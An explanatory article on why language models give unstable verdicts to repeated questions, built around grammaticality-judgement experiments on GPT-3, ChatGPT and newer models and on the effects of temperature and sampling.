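# Why language models answer the same question differently, and how to judge whether their answers are reliable

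## How a language model arrives at a verdict, and what following a rule would require

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next small unit of text is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them questions that have a right answer, such as whether a sentence is correct English, whether a contract contains a certain clause, or whether a number is prime. The same model may answer "yes" to a question once and "no" the next time, and some linguists take this as a sign that it follows no stable rule. Judging that argument, or deciding how far to rely on such an answer, requires understanding how a model produces a word and what it means to have a rule.

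### From a question to a printed word

Language models process text in units called tokens. Many tokens are whole words, and others are fragments that may not match a word's meaningful parts. For example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*).

A model learns by predicting the next token in existing text. After each prediction, the training procedure compares it with the actual next token and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error in that context. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this stage pretraining and list two more after it. Instruction tuning continues the training on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one of which people have marked as better,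 and adjusts the model to favour the better kind. After these stages, a chat model that answers a question is still continuing a text, which consists of the question and any hidden instructions the operator has placed before it.

For the next position in that text the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature, then

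$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, the formula converts these scores to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

A decoding method then picks one of the four tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model with the same context always produces the same string, at least in principle. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers seldom use it with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. The usual method is sampling, which picks a token at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the context, the network computes a new distribution for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the model draws a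 token that marks the end of the output.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. A temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

Suppose a model answering a yes/no question gives "yes" a 70% probability and "no" 30%. It prints only one word, "yes" or less often "no", so the reader can't tell a "yes" that had a 70% probability from one that had 99.9%.

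Lowering the temperature would make the printed word more predictable, though not more correct. Dividing the scores by the temperature $\tau$ raises the odds of "yes" against "no" to the power $1/\tau$. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, which gives "yes" a probability of about 84%. At 0.1, that probability exceeds 99.9%. "Yes" remains the more likely word at every temperature, so if the right answer is "no", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of getting it from 30% to about 16%.

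Not every user can turn the temperature down anyway. For Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *Request and Response* describes temperature as the amount of randomness in the response, with a range from 0 to 1 and a default of 1. But OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports and will ignore.

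### What it is to have a rule

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, found that three OpenAI models gave unstable and often wrong verdicts. They illustrate what they had expected with two sentences, "I ate an apple" and "I eated an apple". An adult English speaker says the first and recognises the second as a mistake whenever it turns up, because they have learned both the rule that forms the past tense and its exceptions. Someone who had learned only the rule would say "eated", while someone who had only memorised "I ate an apple" would have no grounds for rejecting "she eated a pear".

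Someone can internalise a rule, in this sense, without being able to state it. Most people who reject "eated" have never thought about how English forms its past tense, and Chomsky's account of language, as Millière summarises it, rests on grammatical rules that speakers follow unconsciously. The evidence that someone has the rule is therefore that they apply it wherever it holds and recognise every violation. If "I ate an apple" comes up ten times in a task, Dentella and colleagues expect the person to judge it "correct" all ten times, without significant wavering.

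The three researchers allow for some lapses in people, who may be tired or distracted, or hit the wrong key. Models don't get tired or press keys, so the researchers expected them to be at least as stable as people. This assumption is important to their argument but less secure than the rest of it, because a model that samples its words has its own source of variation.

### Grammatical, acceptable and likely

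Calling a sentence "correct" can refer to any of three properties. Grammaticality is whether the sentence conforms to the rules of the language. Acceptability is whether speakers find it all right. Likelihood is how probable it is that anyone would produce it.

Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is the classic demonstration that grammaticality and likelihood differ. Nobody had any reason to say it, yet English speakers sense that it is well formed and that "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not. An ungrammatical sentence can also be more likely than a grammatical one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The verb should agree with "key", but people often make this mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb. The sentence is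 almost certainly more likely to occur than a grammatical one about a key too rusted to fit its keyhole.

Acceptability overlaps with both but is not the same as either. One sentence in the set that Dentella and colleagues used, about an ancient manuscript, is long and hard to follow, with one clause inside another, but it breaks no rule. Another uses "who" where a strict reader would insist on "whom". The researchers label it grammatical, but some speakers would reject it. Linguists still use speakers' judgements as evidence because they assume that people tend to find grammatical sentences more acceptable than ungrammatical ones.

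For a language model, likelihood is the native quantity. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens, each given the tokens before it, yields the probability of the whole sentence, its string probability. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out what this number can and cannot reveal. They treat a sentence as the product of a message, $m$, and an attempt to put that message into words, which goes wrong with some small probability $\epsilon$. Under their simplifying assumptions, the probability of a grammatical sentence $s$ is roughly that of its message, while an ungrammatical version $s'$ with a single error pays a penalty:

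$$\log P(s)\approx \log P(m) \qquad\qquad \log P(s')\approx \log P(m)+\log\epsilon+\text{constant}$$

When both sentences carry the same message, $P(m)$ cancels out of the comparison and the difference reflects grammar. This is the reason to test models on minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature that makes one ungrammatical. When the messages differ, an ungrammatical sentence can get the higher probability because its message is more common. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons.

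The same reasoning predicts that no cut-off on string probability will separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues tested this on five English datasets with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. They pooled all the sentences and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical one scored above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. It did so at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Within minimal pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time.

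### Reporting on language and using it

Dentella and colleagues asked, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", and recorded the yes or no instead of reading off probabilities. Linguists call such an answer a metalinguistic judgement, a statement about language rather than a use of it.

To say whether a sentence is grammatical, a model must know grammar, have learned what "grammatical" means, and be able to answer questions truthfully. Hu and colleagues suggest imagining a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would know the structure of English equally well but could not answer the question. Hu and Frank's *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) treats these extra requirements as demands of the test that can hide an ability the model has.

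There is some evidence that a model's answers to questions about language can differ from what its probabilities indicate. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared such answers with probabilities read directly from the same models. The answers were generally the poorer guide, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that poor answers cannot establish that a model lacks a particular linguistic generalisation.

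Other researchers have looked inside the network. Wang and colleagues took sentences from ordinary text, damaged copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the model's internal activity alone. On English test sets compiled by linguists, the classifier separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probability did. It did worse on pairs in which both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, as one would hope of a grammar detector. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, found a similar separation in 25 models with an even simpler method. They too treat a model's ability to judge a sentence as separate from whether it represents the distinction internally. Neither experiment shows that a model uses this internal distinction when it answers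 a yes/no question.

How much this matters depends on what the questioner wants to know. A linguist who asks whether a model has learned English grammar has good reason to look past an answer that poorly reflects what the model has learned. But someone who plans to act on the model's "yes" has only that answer to rely on, so a poor answer is a fault in the product regardless of what the network contains.

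### Four measures of an answer

An answer has a verdict, which is the part that can be true or false, and a wording. "Yes, that's fine" and "The sentence is correct English" give the same verdict in different words. Four terms describe verdicts over a number of runs. A run is one answer to one question in a fresh session.

- **Stability:** the model gives the same verdict when someone asks the identical question again.
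- **Consistency:** it gives compatible verdicts to questions that differ in wording but bear on the same fact.
- **Accuracy:** the share of its answers that are correct.
- **Reliability:** how far a person can depend on an answer, which takes the other three together.

Stability and accuracy are easy to confuse. Suppose we ask a model whether "I eated an apple" is correct English, where the right verdict is no. The table shows four sets of ten runs that the model might produce, with Y for yes and N for no. A deviation is a run that gave the less frequent verdict in its set.

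| Verdicts in ten runs | Deviations | Correct runs | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNNNNNNNNN | 0 | 10 | stable and right |
| YYYYYYYYYY | 0 | 0 | stable and wrong |
| NNNYNNNNYN | 2 | 8 | unstable, mostly right |
| YNYYYYNYYY | 2 | 2 | unstable, mostly wrong |

Dentella and colleagues point out that a model's stability limits what its accuracy can be. If it deviates from its more frequent answer in two of ten runs of a yes/no question, either two or eight runs are correct. Someone who does not already know the right answer cannot tell which from the number or pattern of deviations.

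Testing a model's consistency requires a second question. Suppose a model always answers yes to "Is this sentence correct?" and also always answers yes to "Does this sentence contain a grammatical mistake?" Its answers to each question are stable, but the two sets contradict each other, so half of the answers are wrong whatever the sentence is. A model with a yes-bias, a tendency to answer yes regardless of the correct answer, would behave like this.

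Dentella and colleagues accept that a model's designers may want some randomness in its output, but their basic requirement for reliability is that the randomness change only an answer's wording, never its truth value. The sampling step cannot enforce this, because it does not distinguish tokens that change the tone from tokens that turn a yes into a no. The probabilities must therefore heavily favor one verdict. If a model puts 40% on "Yes", 35% on "Yes, it is" and 24% on "That is correct English", its wording will vary between runs but its verdict rarely will, because only 1% is left for a no. A model that splits 70/30 between the two verdicts fails the requirement at any ordinary temperature. But a model that answers yes to every question meets it, so the requirement is at most a necessary condition for reliability.

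## The grammar experiments: one sentence judged ten times

Between November 2022 and February 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical, yes or no. They asked ten times per sentence and collected 2,400 judgements. They also asked 80 people about the same sentences. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, but the argument that unstable answers suggest a missing rule relies heavily on this experiment.

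### Eighty sentences and eighty people

The first two models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were versions of GPT-3. OpenAI had tuned the first on text that people had written or rated highly, and added preference alignment for the second. The third was ChatGPT as of February 2023, which also had preference alignment. The researchers left every setting at its default.

The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. The examples in the table are illustrations, and some are shortened versions of test sentences.

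| Phenomenon | Error in the ungrammatical sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plural attraction | The verb agrees with a nearby plural noun, not with its subject | The key to the cabinets are on the table |
| Anaphora | A word like "themselves" does not match the noun it refers to | The foreman who supervised the miners saved themselves |
| Center embedding | A verb is missing from a sentence with one clause inside another | The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant hired was stolen |
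| Comparatives | The sentence compares a number of people with a single person | More couples had a second child than Sandra's sister did |
| Intrusive resumption | A pronoun fills a position that should stay empty | This is the book that I bought it |
| Negative polarity items | A word like "ever" lacks the negation it needs | The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism |
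| Order of adjectives | The adjectives come in the wrong order | A wooden big table |
| Order of adverbs | The adverbs come in the wrong order | She completely probably forgot |

A reader can judge all of these without context, and most of the phenomena appear regularly in the models' own writing. The researchers shuffled all the questions together. They scored each answer on whether it was right and whether it differed from the previous answer about the same sentence.

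The researchers recruited the human participants, all native English speakers, through Prolific, an online platform. Each person judged sentences for only one phenomenon, and ten people judged each set of ten sentences. They saw each sentence ten times, in random order, mixed with attention checks such as "Red is new door the". The median participant took about nine minutes. The researchers discarded data from another 14 people who failed an attention check.

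### A strong pull towards yes

Together the models gave the right answer 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The table breaks this down by model.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of yes-answers | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 0.590 | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.556 | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 0.570 | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

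The last two columns follow from the first two by arithmetic. Half the sentences were grammatical, so if $a$ is a model's accuracy and $y$ its share of yes-answers, then

$$\text{correct on grammatical}=a+y-\tfrac{1}{2}\qquad\qquad\text{correct on ungrammatical}=a-y+\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The model text-davinci-003 accepted more than four in five of the ungrammatical sentences, so its excellent results on the grammatical ones don't show that it could tell the two apart. Its overall accuracy was little better than the 50% a program would score by always answering "yes". The three models did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they did differ in how often they answered yes, so a model's gains on grammatical sentences were offset by losses on ungrammatical ones. None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences.

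People and models did not differ significantly on the grammatical sentences either, but people were far more accurate on the ungrammatical ones.

The models could detect some errors. For instance, text-davinci-002 accepted 69% of the grammatical sentences and 51% of the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues also calculated $d'$, a standard measure of discrimination that compares how often a respondent says yes when yes is right with how often it does so when yes is wrong. A score of zero means no ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the models averaged a low 0.63.

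Results also varied by phenomenon. The models beat chance on ungrammatical sentences only for plural attraction. For center embedding, they were at chance even on grammatical sentences, despite their tendency to answer yes. The researchers think the models do better when word order alone reveals the rule. A model can often get a verb's number right by matching the verb to a noun that fits its meaning, but keeping track of nested clauses requires analyzing the sentence's structure.

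The researchers offer two possible causes for the yes-bias. One is that the developers built in default strategies, such as answering yes when the right answer is unclear. The other is the training data, which presumably contains far more grammatical English than ungrammatical English. The researchers call both speculation, and they cannot distinguish between them with this experiment.

### Oscillations and deviations

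A model might change its verdict once and keep the new one, or it might switch back and forth. Dentella and colleagues therefore used two measures. An oscillation is an answer that differs from the previous answer to the same question. A deviation, as before, is an answer that goes against the more frequent verdict. The researchers illustrate the difference with four sequences of ten answers.

| Answers in order | Oscillations | Deviations |
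|---|---|---|
| YYYYYYYYYN | 1 | 1 |
| YYYYNYYYYY | 2 | 1 |
| YYYYYNNNNN | 1 | 5 |
| YNYNYNYNYN | 9 | 5 |

The first sequence has a single no at the end, so it has one oscillation and one deviation. Moving that no to the middle adds an oscillation, because the verdict changes to no and then back, but there is still only one deviation. YYYYYNNNNN also has one oscillation, but its answers are split evenly, which gives the maximum of five deviations. YNYNYNYNYN has the same five deviations but changes at every step. Ten answers can contain at most nine oscillations, because the first answer has nothing before it.

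The number of deviations thus depends only on how many times a person gave each answer, while the number of oscillations depends on the order of the answers. A person who changed their mind halfway through and kept the new view would produce YYYYYNNNNN, which has many deviations but only one oscillation. Someone who was guessing would produce many of both.

Across the three models, the chance that an answer differed from the previous one was between 18% and 26% (a 95% confidence interval). On average, 1.84 of the ten answers about a sentence, or nearly one in five, differed from the model's more frequent verdict on that sentence.

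The results behind this average vary widely. For text-davinci-003 on grammatical sentences, the researchers estimated fewer than one deviation per sentence. They warn that its yes-bias is a very likely reason, since a model that nearly always answers yes will seldom contradict itself. For text-davinci-002 on ungrammatical sentences, the estimate was between 2.83 and 3.77 deviations. Ten tosses of a fair coin also average 3.77 deviations, because they split five to five only about a quarter of the time. The researchers are therefore too generous when they conclude that the model still preferred one of the two answers because its estimate was below the maximum of five. The oscillations are also consistent with random answering, since in this case the previous answer did not help to predict the next one.

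Models and people again differed mainly on the ungrammatical sentences, where the models had more oscillations and more deviations. Neither measure differed significantly on the grammatical sentences.

### Why instability was not the cause of the errors

An unstable model could still encode the correct verdict for every sentence, with some random process flipping a few of its answers. Taking its majority answer for each sentence would then nearly always recover the correct verdict.

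Dentella and colleagues tested this by keeping only the majority answer for each sentence. Accuracy rose on grammatical sentences and fell on ungrammatical ones. Yes-answers increased from 74.7% to 85.0% of the total, although yes was correct for only 50% of the sentences. In the most extreme case, text-davinci-003 accepted every grammatical sentence, while its accuracy on ungrammatical ones stayed very low.

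The bias grew because taking a majority strengthens whatever tendency is already there, on any question, and here the tendency was towards yes. Suppose an ungrammatical sentence gets seven yes-answers and three no-answers. Three of the ten answers are right, but the majority answer is yes, so taking the majority lowers the score from three out of ten to zero. For a grammatical sentence with the same split, it raises the score from seven out of ten to full marks.

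The deviation count supports the same conclusion. With 1.84 deviations per sentence, the models would have scored about 82% if all their majority answers had been right. They scored 57.2%, so most of the shortfall came from sentences they usually judged wrongly. If anything, the instability reduced the effect of the yes-bias, because some of the deviations were correct no-answers.

### Repetition steadied people but not models

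The researchers also looked at whether answers improved with repetition. People oscillated less the more often they had seen a sentence, and they became more accurate on both kinds of sentence.

The models' answers did not become more stable with repetition. ChatGPT's accuracy seemed to improve somewhat on ungrammatical sentences, while text-davinci-002's fell on both grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Text-davinci-003 gained as much accuracy on grammatical sentences as it lost on ungrammatical ones, which means it was answering yes more often.

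How much this contrast tells us depends on whether the ten repetitions took place in one conversation, which the researchers do not report. If each question opened a new session, the model, unlike a person, had no memory of its earlier answers. Each answer was a new draw from the same probabilities, so later answers could not become steadier than earlier ones. If the repetitions shared a conversation, the earlier verdicts were part of the text the model was continuing, and it could have copied them. Its failure to settle on one answer would then be more surprising.

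A shared conversation explains the drifts in accuracy somewhat better than fresh sessions do, because answers from fresh sessions should not depend on how many sessions came before. But chance, or a change that OpenAI made to a model during the testing, could also have caused the drifts.

People also had the advantage of seeing ten sentences about a single phenomenon repeatedly within a few minutes, which makes it easier to settle on a rule for judging them. The models' questions came from a shuffled pool of all eight phenomena.

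### From unstable answers to missing rules

Dentella and colleagues draw one conclusion from the models' accuracy and another from their instability.

The accuracy results show that the models failed to reject most of the ungrammatical sentences. Knowing English includes being able to tell what is not English, and linguists expect any adequate description of a language to rule out its ungrammatical sentences. The researchers find the failure more striking because the models had received human feedback on bad answers as well as good ones, while children learn to reject such sentences without being systematically corrected.

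If a model had given the same verdict on a sentence each time, even a wrong one, an observer could have inferred that it was applying some strategy. But the verdicts kept changing, with no steady movement from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The researchers say this forces them to consider that the models were applying no rule or heuristic at all, not even an unsuitable one. They call this a "strategy void", in which the answer depends largely on chance, apart from any built-in preferences. On their account, the models could answer the questions but had learned neither the relevant rules of grammar nor what the words mean.

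They expect critics to reply that the models may not have understood the task. They answer that ChatGPT shows a warning when it cannot carry out a request, and none appeared. They also argue that people who claim models have human-like language should accept tests that work on humans, because nothing could count against that claim if its defenders could dismiss any such test as unsuitable for models. Jennifer Hu and several co-authors have since re-analysed the experiment and disputed its conclusion.

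The researchers deny that these models can serve as theories of how humans know a language, though they do not dispute that the models are useful tools.

### ChatGPT-4 and a larger vocabulary of tests

*Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024) tested whether bigger models would do better. In September 2023, the researchers gave ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard the 40 sentences covering four of the eight phenomena (anaphora, center embedding, comparatives and negative polarity items). They again asked about each sentence ten times, and compared the answers with their earlier results from ChatGPT-3.5 and from people.

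Bard did about as well as ChatGPT-3.5, but ChatGPT-4 was clearly better than both.

| Measure | ChatGPT-4 | People | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.3% | 76.1% | yes |
| Chance of an oscillation | 12.5% | 9.6% | yes |
| Deviations per sentence | 1.03 | 0.81 | no |

ChatGPT-4's lead in accuracy came from the grammatical sentences, of which it accepted 93.5%. It was less accurate than people on the ungrammatical ones, though it was the only model in the study to beat chance on those. It also switched between answers less often than people did on grammatical sentences, and more often on ungrammatical ones. When the researchers compared only majority answers, ChatGPT-4 and people no longer differed significantly, but repetition did not make the model's answers more stable.

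ChatGPT-4 still leaned towards saying yes. Dentella and colleagues say it did not show the yes-bias of the earlier models, because it beat chance on ungrammatical sentences. But its accuracy of 80.3% overall and 93.5% on grammatical sentences implies about 67% on ungrammatical ones, so it said yes about 63% of the time. On the full set of eight phenomena, text-davinci-002 had said yes 60% of the time. The main change was that ChatGPT-4 was much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

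Two things make the comparison less certain. The researchers had put the test sentences online before they tested ChatGPT-4 and Bard, and they acknowledge that the models may have been exposed to them. The human figures are also a little unclear, because the researchers describe the comparison group as 80 people, but under the 2023 design only 40 of them judged sentences from these four phenomena. If the averages include the other 40, they partly reflect sentences that ChatGPT-4 was not tested on, which matters when the gaps are only four percentage points in accuracy and three in oscillation.

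The researchers conclude that size helps, and that it is possible but unlikely that size alone will close the remaining gap.

### Asking about meaning instead of grammar

Some critics had objected to using metalinguistic questions to test what a model knows. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) responded with questions that need no grammatical vocabulary. For example, they gave models the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy.

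There were 40 such questions, all with common verbs, no negation, and names in place of pronouns. The researchers asked each question three times with no limit on the length of the answer and three times with an instruction to answer in one word. They tested seven models: ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bard, Gemini, Llama 2, Falcon and Mixtral. They tested Gemini in February 2024 and the others in December 2023. They also tested 400 people, who each answered half of the questions three times.

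As a group, the models were no more accurate than chance. ChatGPT-4 was the most accurate at 83%, ahead of Falcon and Llama 2 at 66%. In one test, the prompt stated that John had read to himself, Anthony and Franck. Gemini wrongly answered that it was impossible to know whether Franck had been read to without more information, such as what John was reading.

In this study, the researchers counted a question as stable if all three answers agreed. The share of stable questions ranged from 66% for Bard to 83% for Falcon. Gemini reached 80%, but many of its stable answers were wrong. One-word answers were more accurate and more stable than long ones. People were mostly right, and their answers almost never changed.

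These percentages can't be compared with the deviation counts from the grammar tests, because three answers are a much weaker check than ten. A model that gives the less frequent verdict one time in ten will still give three matching answers about 73% of the time. The researchers don't say whether the repetitions shared a conversation, either here or in the ChatGPT-4 test.

In the study, the models' answers varied even when the questions weren't about grammar, which weakens the explanation that asking about grammar caused the variation. Dentella and colleagues argue that the models may lack a mechanism for combining grammatical and semantic information into the meaning of a sentence.

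### Repeated grammar questions on newer models

All the stability figures so far come from models tested between November 2022 and February 2024. Two studies from the summer of 2026 repeated grammar questions on newer models. Both contain some information about stability, but neither counted oscillations or deviations, so the published counts still describe old models.

Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, showed models two sentences and asked which was more acceptable. They used 1,184 pairs based on examples from a linguistics journal, and sent each pair 50 times in independent sessions at a temperature of 0.5. For each pair, they calculated how often the model chose the sentence linguists prefer. A rate near 100% means the model was both right and stable, while a rate near 50% means it kept changing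 its choice.

GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates close to 100% for most pairs. The much older GPT-3.5 had rates scattered across the whole range, and Llama 4 Maverick's rates varied from pair to pair roughly as people's do. All the models were weakest on binding, which concerns what a word like "himself" can refer to. One difficult pair was "Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of himself" and the same sentence with "herself".

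This looks like progress in stability, but the test was easier in two ways. A bias toward answering yes can't affect a choice between two sentences, and a temperature of 0.5 makes the more likely answer even more likely. The order of the sentences could also have affected the results, because the better sentence always comes first in the sample prompts and Liu and Reiter do not say that they varied the order. If they did not, a model that tended to pick the first sentence would have looked both accurate and stable.

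The other study, *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), points the opposite way. It tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026 on grammar in 30 languages, with 100 sentences per language. It used a separate request for each sentence and ran the whole test three times at each model's default temperature. The median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst runs in the same language was 22 percentage points.

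That figure describes whole test scores, but it also gives the minimum number of individual verdicts that changed. On a fixed set of 100 sentences, accuracy can differ by 22 points only if at least 22 verdicts differ. The true number is probably higher, because changes from wrong to right cancel out changes from right to wrong in the score.

The gap is also wider than the roughly 10 points that Burkert and colleagues would expect from random sampling of each answer. Many verdicts must therefore have shifted in the same direction within a run, but the scores alone do not show why.

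But they had chosen very hard sentences. A sentence entered the test only if at least two of five models misjudged it, and even the best model got only about 68% right. Liu and Reiter's pairs were mostly easy for current models. The two results are compatible if newer models answer consistently on easy sentences but still vary on sentences that are almost too hard for them to judge.

M-GATE also bears on the yes-bias. In the 2023 experiment, answering yes always meant accepting the sentence, so nobody could tell whether the models favored the word "yes" or were too willing to accept sentences. Burkert and colleagues asked whether a sentence had any grammar or spelling issues, so accepting it meant answering no. The models still erred mostly by accepting incorrect sentences. In most languages, the linguists who wrote the sentences also found it harder to write correct ones that models would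 reject than incorrect ones that models would accept. The models and languages differ from those of 2023, so this does not settle what caused the earlier bias, but it suggests that models can tend to let errors pass without favoring the word "yes".

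## Why the same question gets different answers

The counts of changed verdicts in the grammar experiments do not alone show what caused the changes. A verdict can change because of the random choice of tokens, rounding errors in the model's calculations, changes to the service that runs the model, or earlier messages in the conversation. An evaluator who sees only the text can often tell these causes apart by looking at the pattern of answers, or by changing one condition and asking again.

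### A draw from divided probabilities

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability $p$ in every run and "no" otherwise. If each run is a fresh session, no answer depends on the one before it. Two successive runs differ when a yes precedes a no or a no precedes a yes, and each of those orders has probability $p(1-p)$. Ten runs agree when all of them are yes or all of them are no. So

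$$P(\text{two runs differ})=2p(1-p)\qquad\qquad P(\text{ten runs agree})=p^{10}+(1-p)^{10}$$

| Probability of "yes" | Two successive runs differ | Ten runs all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 42% | 3% |
| 90% | 18% | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 60% |
| 99% | 2% | 90% |

If a model gives one verdict 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that ten runs will include both.

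An average over many questions can hide very different patterns. Dentella and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 had a 12.5% chance of changing its verdict on a sentence from one run to the next. The model would have that average if its verdicts split roughly 93 to 7 on every sentence, or if they split evenly on a quarter of the sentences and never changed on the rest.

When sampling causes the variation, the answers come in random order, which helps an evaluator identify sampling as the cause. If $k$ of $n$ answers are yes, a random order contains $2k(n-k)/n$ switches between yes and no on average, so seven yes answers and three no answers should produce about four. A single switch halfway through, or a switch at every step, suggests another cause. If the evaluator repeats the test on another day, the questions that got mixed answers should get mixed answers again.

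How much answers vary also depends on how many different answers a question allows. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, ran seven models many times on the same tests at a temperature of 1. A model's best and worst runs differed by at most 2.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 11 to 27.5 points on programming tasks. Part of that gap arises because there were 3,000 multiple-choice questions but only 164 programming tasks, and scores vary more on smaller tests.

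Newer models still vary a lot in their answers to open-ended questions. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) repeatedly asked models to identify the main themes in a fixed set of customer comments. When Claude Opus 4.8 worked directly from 1,000 comments, about three quarters of the themes in one run had no match in another. With a system that looked up themes already assigned to each comment, only about a tenth had no match. The measure matches themes by how similar their names are, so it may count some rewordings as changes, but the gap between the two methods remained when the researchers made the matching stricter or looser.

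### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers far more stable without changing what the model has learned. A 70/30 split between two answers at a temperature of 1 becomes about 84/16 at 0.5. Two runs then differ 26% of the time instead of 42%, and ten runs all agree 19% of the time instead of 3%. At a temperature of 0.1, ten runs would all agree more than 99% of the time.

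Lowering the temperature can still change a model's score on a test. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives one answer a 70% probability and the other 30%. If the more likely answer is right on 60 questions, the model will get about 54 right at that temperature, because it sometimes samples the less likely answer. It will get about 57 right at 0.5 and 60 near zero. Lowering the temperature can't raise the score above 60, and near zero the model gives the same 40 wrong answers almost every time. If the more likely answer were right on only 40 questions, the same change would lower the score from about 46 to 40.

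Song and colleagues found both effects in real models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 58.5% of the programming tasks with greedy decoding, but only 31.8% on average with sampling. On the multiple-choice questions, it scored slightly lower with greedy decoding (47.8%) than with sampling (50.7%). Greedy decoding did better in most of their tests. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that lower temperatures made the programs written by an early version of ChatGPT more similar from run to run, but hardly changed the share of tests those programs passed.

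An evaluator can lower the temperature to test whether random sampling is causing the answers to change. If it is, they should change less often. But some large commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7, don't let users set the temperature. GPT-5 doesn't either, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Bagal and colleagues left eight models at their providers' defaults because the interfaces had no temperature control that meant the same thing for all of them.

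People who run an openly available model on their own computers can still choose the temperature. With a hosted model, the evaluator has to look up whether the exact version allows this. If a service accepts the temperature setting but ignores it, lowering the temperature will have no effect, and an evaluator could easily mistake this for proof that sampling was not involved.

### Reasoning that branches before the verdict

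Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. Each token they sample becomes part of the text they continue, so a small early difference can lead to a different conclusion.

Song and colleagues give an example with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Manny has signed up for ten karate classes for $60, and his parents will not sign him up again if the price works out at more than $10 per class attended. How many classes can he miss? He has to attend at least six, so the answer is four.

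Two of the sampled answers start with the same two sentences, which correctly calculate that each class costs $6 if Manny attends all ten. The final answer in one is that he can miss all ten, because $6 is below the limit. In the other, it is that he can miss up to nine. Two more samples give 1 and 16. Across 128 samples, 89% of the answers were wrong.

Greedy decoding gave the correct answer, and the researchers count this as a success. But the printed reasoning subtracts the $6 price per class from 10, which gives 4 only by coincidence. Repeating that run would have produced the same correct answer from the same faulty reasoning.

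A yes/no question can branch in the same way. Take the sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table". Suppose that 70% of a model's runs begin by identifying "key" as the subject, and the other 30% begin with "cabinets". Suppose also that a run that starts with "key" rejects the sentence 99% of the time, while a run that starts with "cabinets" accepts it 99% of the time. The overall probability of a "no" is

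$$0.7\times0.99+0.3\times0.01\approx0.70$$

In each run, the model gives its final verdict a probability of 99%, because the reasoning it has already written makes the other verdict unlikely. Yet three runs in ten end in the opposite verdict from the rest. Measuring the probability at the last word would therefore make the answer look much more stable than it is.

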